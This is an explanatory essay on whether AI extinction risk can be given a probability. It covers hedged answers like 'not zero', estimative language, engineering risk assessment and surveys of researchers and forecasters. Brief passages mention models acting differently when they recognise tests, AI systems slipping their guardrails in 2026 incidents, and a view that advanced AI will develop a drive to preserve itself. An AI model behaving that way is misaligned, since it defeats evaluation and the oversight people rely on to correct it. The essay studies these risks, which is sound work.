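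(1 − r)^200,000

If the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one in a million chance of surviving to the present. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10%. The researchers concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

The lower of those limits comes to about 1 in 870 per century. If our three speakers all mean the next hundred years, the one who says 1 in 1,000 puts the risk from AI just under the probable limit for all natural causes combined. The one who says 1 in 10 puts it at 87 times that limit, and the one who says 1 in 10 million puts it more than 11,000 times below.

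These are upper limits, and the true natural rate could be far lower. Using the longer survival of the whole genus *Homo*, the same paper found that the yearly risk is probably under 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. Even 1 in 1,000 looks high by comparison. People can only look back on a past that humans survived, which could bias the estimates, but the paper concluded that this was unlikely to change the results. It also stated that a long record of survival gives no similar assurance about dangers our ancestors never faced, so that record can't show that the risk from AI is low.

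### What listeners hear

People rarely take an answer only literally. The philosopher Paul Grice called what a speaker conveys without saying it "implicature". He argued that listeners normally assume a speaker is cooperating, which means giving as much information as the conversation needs, saying only what they have evidence for, and keeping to the point. When an answer seems to fall short, listeners look for an explanation in which the speaker is still cooperating.

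One of Grice's examples resembles Ibrahim's case. Someone planning a trip to France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than the traveller needs, and the obvious explanation is that the speaker doesn't know which town. "It's not zero" was also less than Royle wanted, and Ibrahim openly explained why in her next sentence, about guessing.

But many people will see "not zero" without the sentence that follows it, and may draw other conclusions. If a nervous passenger asks a pilot about the odds of a crash and the pilot says "not zero", the passenger will be alarmed that the pilot chose not to say "tiny", even though "not zero" is true of every flight. On the other hand, a reader who has just seen Hinton's 10% to 20% may take "not zero" as a polite way of saying "much less than that", reasoning that someone who believed 10% would have said so.

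Ibrahim's job can also make her answer sound either more or less alarming. Her company sells AI, so admitting that it might kill everyone goes against her interests, and many people will treat the admission as a warning for that reason. Others will notice that it is the smallest admission she could have made. The listener's prior beliefs probably matter most, and "not zero" would raise the estimate of someone who had never considered the danger.

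The same wording can sound much more urgent in other circumstances. In September 2026, about a month after Ibrahim's interview, Axios wrote that AI researchers "shook the world" by acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. Nobody reported that reaction to Ibrahim's answer. The alarm came from the deadline and the researchers' other statements. One of them, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous.

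### Sherman Kent's odds

American intelligence officers ran into this problem in 1951, when an official estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

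Kent tried to fix the problem with a table. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean about 7%, give or take 5. On that scale, the speaker who puts the odds at 1 in 10 should say that AI will "almost certainly not" wipe out humanity, but most people wouldn't describe a 10% chance of everyone dying that way. The other two speakers' odds are above zero but below 2%, where Kent's lowest band ends. He made the table for questions such as whether one country would invade another, and it has no terms for small chances of enormous disasters.

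Kent's treatment of the word "possible" is more useful here. He wanted analysts to reserve it, without adjectives, for important events whose odds they could not estimate, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. He noted that in ordinary speech people use it for something with a lowish probability, perhaps under 20% or 40%, rather than for the whole range of "non-zero probability". Because Ibrahim refused to guess, her answer fits Kent's recommended use, but a newspaper reader may easily take it in the everyday sense. Kent also warned that readers would stop heeding the word if they had seen too many trivial "possibles", and by 2026 "non-zero" had become common enough in talk about AI for that to be a real concern.

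A survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers tested how much people agree on what such words mean. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, counted a consensus when at least 70% of people chose a figure within 10 points of the most common answer. "Probably" passed easily. "Possibly" failed, because only about half of each group chose a figure within 10 points of the most common answer, 50%. "Some slight chance" passed, with a most common answer of around 10%. Policy officers generally gave lower figures than analysts, so the people who had to act on a warning tended to read it as less likely than its writers intended.

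Wark's survey was informal and did not include "not zero". Respondents could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a phrase meant 1 in 1,000 had to choose between 0 and 10%. The survey is good evidence that people interpret vague words differently, but it doesn't show how they interpret a phrase that might mean one chance in a million.

Later research found that wording can affect a decision even when people take it to imply the same number. In a 1999 study, the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun told some people there was "some possibility" that a migraine treatment would help, and told others that this was "quite uncertain". People understood both phrases to mean roughly 30%, but they recommended the treatment far more often after the first. "Not zero" seems to work like "some possibility" because it draws attention to the event happening, while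 "very unlikely" draws attention to it not happening. A speaker who puts the odds at 1 in 1,000 could honestly use either phrase.

All three of our speakers would be telling the literal truth, but they would not be equally candid. If the speaker at 1 in 10 said only "not zero", most people would feel misled on learning the real figure. The speaker at 1 in 10 million could be accused of frightening people for nothing. The phrase suits the speaker at 1 in 1,000 better, and it best suits someone with no figure in mind, which is how Ibrahim described herself.

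### The same words from Demis Hassabis

Hassabis had been answering the question this way for more than two years before Ibrahim's interview. In February 2024, the hosts of Hard Fork asked for his p(doom) in the episode *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI*. He replied that putting a probability on it was nonsense, but that he knew the risk was non-zero and deserved careful research. He took the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun as a sign that nobody knows, and hoped to have a better answer in five years. That would be 2029, about a year before the date by which he now thinks AGI could arrive.

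The disagreement is weaker evidence than Hassabis suggested. Two eminent people can disagree because one has the worse argument, and Hassabis is better placed than almost anyone to judge whose is worse.

Hassabis went further in July 2025. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he said he had no figure because one would imply "a level of precision that is not there", and then called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". The second phrase adds to Ibrahim's answer by saying that the risk is probably too large to reasonably ignore. Fridman had asked about the probability that human civilisation destroys itself, which would include a nuclear war without AI, but Hassabis answered about AI. He thought research into the risks probably needed ten times the effort it was getting.

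Accounts of his next statement, at an Axios event in San Francisco in December 2025, differ on what he called non-zero. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, an unofficial summary, applies the word to p(doom) and says he dismissed exact percentages as "nonsense because no one knows". The Russian broadcaster RT, in *‘Catastrophic outcomes’ could accompany rise of advanced AI* (2025), applies it to the possibility that advanced systems could "jump the guardrail". That is a much milder event than extinction, and AI models did more or less that in the incidents of summer 2026. The organiser's account, Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), includes neither remark but reports his concern about "catastrophic outcomes" such as cyberattacks on energy and water supplies, which he thought were probably almost happening already.

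According to TeamDay, Hassabis also said that if the risk is non-zero, "you must put significant resources and attention on that". This follows only if the risk is also large enough to matter, since the risk from the wasps is non-zero too. He had told Fridman that the risk from AI was probably non-negligible.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis gave no odds and wrote that nobody knows for sure what will happen. He concluded, as he had with Fridman, that so much uncertainty and such high stakes call for "cautious optimism". Someone just as uncertain could conclude that companies should stop until they know more. Choosing between these policies requires at least a rough idea of how large the risk is, which "non-zero" doesn't provide.

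Ibrahim worked under Hassabis for eight years, and like him she says that the risk is above zero and that a more exact figure would be false precision. Google DeepMind may have agreed on this answer as a company line, which would be sensible because any percentage from an executive would become a headline, while "not zero" is almost impossible to prove wrong. But colleagues also pick up each other's phrases, and people outside the company use this one too. The interviews don't show that anyone told Ibrahim what to say, and even if someone did, she could still believe it.

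## Whether a number would be only a guess

Ibrahim said only that the odds were "not zero" because anything more specific would be a guess. A probability is more than a guess if somebody else can check its support, which can come from past frequency, a model of the system, or judgement. An insurer uses frequency when it counts how many young drivers crashed last year. A model of a fair die gives each face a one in six chance before anyone rolls it. A doctor whose patient has a rare combination of illnesses may have neither frequencies nor a model, and so rely on judgement to say that an operation will probably work.

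The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that none of these yields a probability of extinction from AI that governments should act on. They are much less worried about extinction than Ibrahim seems to be, but they offer the fullest defence of her refusal to give a number.

### The case against a figure

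Narayanan and Kapoor begin by arguing that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason, and that a bare percentage isn't one. Nobody would act on an announcement that aliens had an 80% chance of landing within ten years without first asking for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the quality of these particular figures, not to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise or to companies using such forecasts privately. They also accept that a unique event can have a probability in principle.

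Estimating a probability from past frequency requires a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. For car accidents, changing the reference class might move the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. We can't learn much from any of these about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that every event differs somewhat from earlier ones, but it is hard to dispute that human extinction from AI would differ far more than most.

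Astronomers can model the risk from asteroids. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate how often an asteroid big enough to cause a global catastrophe will arrive. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big that is. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and politics, and nobody has equations for those. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the probability of a permanent existential outcome into the part that comes through a civilisation-scale catastrophe and the part that does not. This division is valid whatever the numbers are, so it can't be used to work them out. The economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)* uses what the paper calls "rough numerical guesses".

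Without a reference class or a model, forecasters rely on judgement, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions, such as elections, does not show that a forecaster can predict alien landings or human extinction from AI.

They also compare a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability, with one who is just as good but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. On one common scoring rule, each would need to make around a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would have the better score. A person could therefore exaggerate rare dangers enormously without much harm to their record.

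That figure depends heavily on the set-up, though. If both forecasters answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%, and about a thousand such questions would usually be enough to separate them. As a cruder check, if someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none happens, the forecasts look too high, because if they were right there was only about a 5% chance of that. So tests can catch people who exaggerate rare events in general, but no test can show whether skill at predicting dam failures and coups carries over to AI extinction. For that, the simpler point about elections and aliens is enough.

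Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the guesses are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This is plausible, but other biases could make the guesses too low. Someone who thought AI would probably kill everyone might refuse to build it, and staff at AI companies have reasons to play the danger down. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are reasons the guesses might be too low, but find them less persuasive.

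### What the critics reply

Hickman (2024) answered them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* while working at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. She argues that numbers help people say what they expect, reason about events with no clear reference class, and put their reputations at stake.

In her main example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The worrier, who had given such an attack an 80% chance, raises their estimate only to 10.2%. The sceptic, who had given it a 1% chance, raises theirs to one in a thousand. The size of each change shows how surprised each person was, which a reader couldn't tell if both had only said they were "more concerned".

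The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. An event with a prior probability of 1% can raise the probability of anything else by a factor of 100 at most, so the sceptic should end up no higher than one in 10,000. This error helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if she had written that the sceptic became "much more worried".

Hickman also describes how the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still contradicting each other. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that a crowd's forecast can usefully follow the news, but wars between neighbours have happened many times, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of ordinary political events. Hickman's stronger point is that much of the value lies in identifying the events that would come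 before a catastrophe, which people can forecast and then check.

Bayesians also reply that anyone who acts already has a rough figure, whether or not they state it. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an AI-enabled attack blacks out the American grid before 2030. Someone who would happily pay $1 for the ticket but wouldn't pay $10 puts the chance of such an attack between 1% and 10%. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) appeals to decision theory to support the general claim that a rational person must treat uncertainty as a matter of probability.

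Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. *The Economics of p(doom)* repeats a related warning about Metaculus, whose users can safely predict survival because their points won't matter if everyone is dead. But a decision about whether to buy a safety measure can take the place of a bet. Suppose the measure costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that the buyer counts as a $1 trillion loss. It is worth buying if the disaster's probability is above one in 1,000. A company that values the loss this way and still declines to buy is acting as if the probability is lower than that.

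The bet shows only whether someone's probability is above or below a threshold, and that threshold depends on how they value the loss. But it does show that people who decline to state a probability still rely on one. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, makes a similar point about risk management, where the probabilities are often imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' opinions. He thinks people have to work with them anyway whenever doing nothing is one of the choices.

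Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, and say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay, objected that the uncertainty applies to their position too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how they can tell that restrictions would raise it. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if it is high.

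They answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. Price would put it on whoever wants to dismiss the danger, because being wrong about that would do much more harm. These are views about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and neither follows from the probability being hard to estimate. Englander's objection seems to me to work against the advice on restrictions, but not against the criticism of the numbers.

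### How engineers put odds on accidents

Ibrahim told Fortune that her caution was "the engineer in me". But engineers regularly put numbers on accidents that they have never seen.

Aviation's best-known number is one in a billion. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it starts from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, each of them can use up only a hundredth of that allowance:

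10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers can't confirm the rate by running one aircraft and waiting. They test the parts and combine the results. If three independent units each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The result depends heavily on their independence. If one failure in every thousand had a cause that disabled all three, such as a shared software fault, they would fail together about once in a million hours, a thousand times as often.

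The FAA, the American aviation regulator, doesn't insist on a number for everything. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for aircraft makers, treats analysis as a supplement to engineering judgement. The FAA also exempts emergency lighting and some escape equipment from the usual probability rules, because passengers might have to evacuate in so many different situations that nobody can determine the odds. Ibrahim could cite this as a precedent, but the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests for that equipment instead.

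Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with reactors. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could produce it. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and works forward through each safety system that might stop it. The study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later, a core at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small leak and a series of operator errors. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk, so its account of how accidents happen was useful even to people who doubted its estimate of the odds.

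### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

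These could be compared with data from past flights. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 rocket flights and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. After allowing for early design faults and for special care with parts, Feynman thought a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be achievable for each rocket, but 1 in 1,000 probably was not. NASA officials replied that these were uncrewed rockets. Because the shuttle carried people, they wrote, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

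In its documents, NASA also contrasted "numerical probability usage" with "engineering judgment", and said that crewed flight relied on the second. But NASA's appeal to judgement protected a belief that the record did not support. Feynman wondered why, if officials were relying on engineering judgement, they were so far from the judgement of the engineers. This complicates the view that refusing to give a number is the typical engineer's attitude.

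The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and lost two crews, or about one flight in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers' 1 in 100 had been right. The engineers' figure was rough, but it would have been a far better guide than the managers' figure or no figure.

However, the engineers who tried to stop the launch didn't need a percentage. Price recounts how Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. They knew which part might fail and why. Earlier flights had come back with eroded seals, and their safe return had reassured officials. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected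 that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. A specific warning like Boisjoly's can be a better reason to act than a number, but saying the risk is "not zero" provides neither.

### Why AI is harder

Traditional risk assessment assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this approach is a poor fit for AI models, because people use them for almost anything and their inner workings are opaque. AI systems also change faster than a reactor, which may run for decades with much the same equipment. AI companies replace their best models within months, and customers connect the existing ones to new tools in the meantime.

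There are also no human extinctions to count, whereas Ullian had 121 failed rockets. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) observes that nobody should test whether AI would cause extinction unless they are already confident that it wouldn't. Even indirect evidence usually requires someone to build powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one. Smaller failures can help, as the eroded seals should have done. The incidents of summer 2026 are data of this sort, though the misbehaviour fell far short of a takeover.

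The difference that worries me most is that an AI system may change its behaviour when people test it. A rubber seal that leaks in the cold will leak whether or not anyone is testing it, so a thousand successful tests are good evidence about the next seal from the same factory. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that models are already good at recognising tests and sometimes act differently in them. If a model recognises its tests, a thousand successful ones may be evidence only about how it behaves in tests.

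Some researchers are adapting the engineers' methods anyway. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) presents a framework in which, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors search systematically for hazards, trace how each might lead to harm, record their assumptions, and give a band of risk instead of a single probability. The method is new, and Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on best practice. Even so, the European Union's code of practice already asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate such risks with "state of the art" methods.

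### Giving a range

Philosophers and statisticians have a formal version of the band, called imprecise probability, in which a person holds every credence that the evidence does not rule out, rather than just one. This also offers a way to answer the argument from betting. Suppose somebody's range for extinction from AI this century is 0.1% to 20%. If a ticket paid $100 on an equally uncertain event, this person could buy it at 10 cents, sell it at $20 and decline to trade at any price in between.

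A range can still settle some decisions. Suppose a disaster would destroy 1,000 units of whatever we care about, and a safeguard would halve its probability, p. The safeguard is then worth 500p units, which is 0.5 at the bottom of the range and 100 at the top. So whichever probability in the range is correct, the safeguard is worth having if it uses up 0.2 units and not worth having if it uses up 150.

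At a cost of 10 units, the answer depends on where in the range the true probability lies. One cautious rule is to judge each option by its worst case, which here means acting as if the probability were 20%. A more permissive rule allows either choice. I find neither fully satisfying. Under the cautious rule, the decision depends entirely on the top of the range, so people will argue about whether that should be 20% or 40%. The permissive rule doesn't help anyone choose in the very cases where people disagree.

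If the estimate is only "above 0", the safeguard could be worth anything from practically nothing to 500 units, so the estimate can't settle whether to buy it at any price in between. Suppose researchers then make a discovery that is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The range from 0.1% to 20% becomes roughly 1% to 71%. But the range "above 0" stays the same, because whatever probability above 0 someone names, some starting probability was low enough to stay below it after the discovery.

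Someone can turn a range into a single number by weighting the figures inside it, but the number depends on the weights. If every doubling between 0.1% and 20% is equally likely to contain the right figure, the average is about 3.8% and the middle value about 1.4%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that two deeper kinds of uncertainty affect any estimate of doom. People may not know all the possible outcomes, and they may not know what their options would lead to. A wider range can partly allow for this, but nobody can say exactly how much wider it should be.

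Ibrahim's reason for refusing to give a number is a good reason not to say "7%", but a weaker one for not giving a range, which wouldn't imply much precision.

### Worried people who refuse

Others at Google DeepMind also turn the question down. Hassabis has called such figures nonsense, and Nanda refuses to give his p(doom) in public, although he has made AI safety his career. He told 80,000 Hours that people anchor on what a prominent person says without asking whether that person knows the subject. Being skilled at studying the insides of models does not make him an authority on economics, geopolitics and the other subjects a forecast would need.

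Nanda also thinks the number would change little. AI might turn out to be safe by default, or making it safe might be impossible with present methods, and he wants people to plan for both possibilities and for those in between. More exact probabilities might shift how much effort goes to each, but "probably not that much". This is close to choosing actions that do well across the range of possibilities. The approach works for Nanda because he thinks the bad outcomes are plausible enough to plan for, which is a stronger claim than "not zero". It would work less well for a government deciding whether to stop AI development, since stopping could be an enormous mistake at one end of the range and essential at the other.

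Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the best-known pessimists about AI and also dislikes p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his objections. He argues that two people with the same number may have completely different ideas of how AI works. He also argues that most people aren't trained to give calibrated probabilities, and that forcing a vague intuition into a number may distort it. He thinks people now use the number as a badge of identity, like "some sort of weird astrological sign".

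His most important objection is that a useful probability has to depend on what people do. Suppose the risk is 30% if companies race each other and 3% if they cooperate, and both are equally likely. The overall figure is 16.5%, which doesn't show that cooperating instead of racing would cut the risk to a tenth. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed a related problem. Scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because people have to build it, and companies try to make it controllable as part of making a product that customers want.

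Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. That question would fit Ibrahim's view that the outcome depends on what people do, and her answer would reveal much more about her beliefs than a percentage. But several people who replied to his objections found it no easier to answer. One asked whose policy he meant. Another pointed out that no policy makes extinction impossible, so anyone who answers has to decide whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or lower.

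## The probabilities that researchers and forecasters give

Ibrahim, Hassabis and Nanda have all declined to put a figure on the risk, but thousands of other people have given one. Individual answers run from 0% to 100%. The median, or middle answer, has been as low as 0.38% among skilled forecasters and around 50% among people waiting to hear a talk about the danger. Some of this spread is real disagreement about AI, and the rest comes from who answered and how the question was worded.

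### The survey of 2,778 researchers

The best-known figure, 5%, comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 the group wrote to everyone it could find who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people replied, 15% of those the invitations reached. They offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views about risk would not affect whether they took part.

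Respondents were all asked to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person then received one of three more direct questions at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wordings. The general version is how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second is how likely people's inability to control advanced AI is to cause the same outcome, and the third adds a 100-year limit to the general version.

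| Question | People answering | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of five long-run outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the general version, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median was 5% for extinction from AI by any means and 10% for extinction through loss of control, which is only one of those means and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Respondents were randomly assigned a version of the question, and the shares giving 10% or more differed by only four percentage points, which could easily be luck. Because people like round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, so what looks like a mistake in logic may not be one.

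The median also doesn't show how widely the researchers' answers varied. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the raw answers to the general version of the question and found a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. News reports said the researchers put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 5%, which is also wrong because the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that the answers don't show how much of the probability was for literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low.

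Ibrahim claimed only that the odds are not zero, so it matters how many researchers answered exactly zero. The published results for 2023 do not include that number, but they set limits on it. Grace and colleagues found that 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst of the five outcomes, so at most 36% can have given the worst one 0%. On the general extinction question, the middle 90% of answers begins at 0%, so at least about one person in 20 said zero. In the 2022 round, a quarter of respondents gave 0% to an extremely bad outcome. Most researchers would therefore accept "not zero", while a sizeable minority gave answers that contradict it, though some of them were probably rounding.

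AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, replying to a question in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). In November 2026 Kauk was still using the three-year-old answers from 2023, the source of the most quoted number in the debate, so the newer ones had probably not appeared by then.

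### Objections to the survey

Several researchers complained about the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" point of view, and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day outdo people at everything. That objection is fair for the question with five outcomes, but it doesn't apply to the three direct questions, which don't require the assumption and had medians at least as high.

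Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. One version of the question names loss of control but leaves out every step between that and the disaster. Van Erven also thought vague talk of extinction distracts from more urgent harms.

Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noticed that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do work, and suspected that the people who reply are more junior. She was right, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as invitees overall. But their views were much the same, with 59% of them giving the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among people with 20 years or more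 in their field, the share was 48%.

Critics also pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funding comes from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. AI Impacts adds that money for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular donor. Neither reply rules out unconscious bias among the organisers. The stronger defence is that they published the exact questions and put the anonymised answers online.

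Non-response is a harder problem. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the results, argued that researchers who aren't worried may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts replied that the invitation didn't mention risk, that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median estimate of 5%. These facts make it unlikely that activists produced the result.

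But the median could still move quite easily. Since 58% of the 15% who replied gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, the share for everyone contacted is:

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × q

If fewer than about 49% of the people who didn't reply would have given a probability of at least 5%, the share across both groups would be below half, and the true median would be less than 5%. A nine-point gap in that share between people who replied and people who didn't would be enough. A much larger gap would be needed to bring the median close to zero.

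Dietterich doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis, and the survey's results support him. When Grace and colleagues asked how many years it would be until machines had a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task, the combined answer was 17 years. When they named some years and asked for probabilities instead, it was 34 years. Grace doesn't treat the forecasts as reliable, but she argues that they were worth collecting because they disproved an earlier claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The survey is good evidence against that claim, but much weaker evidence that the risk is 5%.

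### What researchers worry about most

Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked 4,260 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They did not ask for probabilities. Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by other misuse with 10%, misinformation with 9% and jobs with 7%. The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and worry about how people use it.

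The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity, but is almost certain it will spread false information widely during elections, can reasonably name false information as their concern. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also ranked false information first among 11 possible harms, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London team counted "alignment and control", which made up 4% of answers, separately from extinction, although arguments that AI could cause extinction usually involve loss of control.

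Still, the 3% figure is evidence against the idea that AI laboratories are full of people thinking about the end of the world. In the same survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks. AI Impacts points out that the London team's response rate was about 4%, roughly a quarter of the rate in AI Impacts' own survey, so the doubts about who replies apply here at least as strongly. The London survey is also old for this field. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that it came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

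### Superforecasters against specialists

Knowing how AI works doesn't make researchers good at forecasting. In 2022 Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues held a tournament in which specialists and 88 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, so their question was much closer to literal extinction than the AI Impacts questions are.

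Grace and colleagues report that the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The median was 3% for specialists in AI, 2% for specialists in nuclear and biological risk, and 4.75% for 15 people who study existential risk in general. The AI specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but the groups were small and the 95% intervals for these two medians overlap, running from 0.49% to 10% for the AI specialists and from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters.

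Months of argument during the tournament did little to close the gap. The organisers tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. They reported in 2024 that the worried group still put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The groups were much closer on the chance that AI would have extremely bad effects on humanity within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at about 30% and the worried group at about 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, as the sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive later and people to have more time to adapt.

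AI has progressed faster than the sceptics expected. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction, though it's unclear by how much. Underestimating progress in mathematics is some evidence that they underestimate AI progress in general, but it isn't evidence about whether a capable AI would kill anyone. The organisers found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their views about extinction.

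A smaller survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), examined the beliefs behind these estimates. Field wrote to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. The respondents fell into two groups. One sees AI as a tool that people control. Its members tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

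Of all the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so the respondents did not divide neatly into two camps. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

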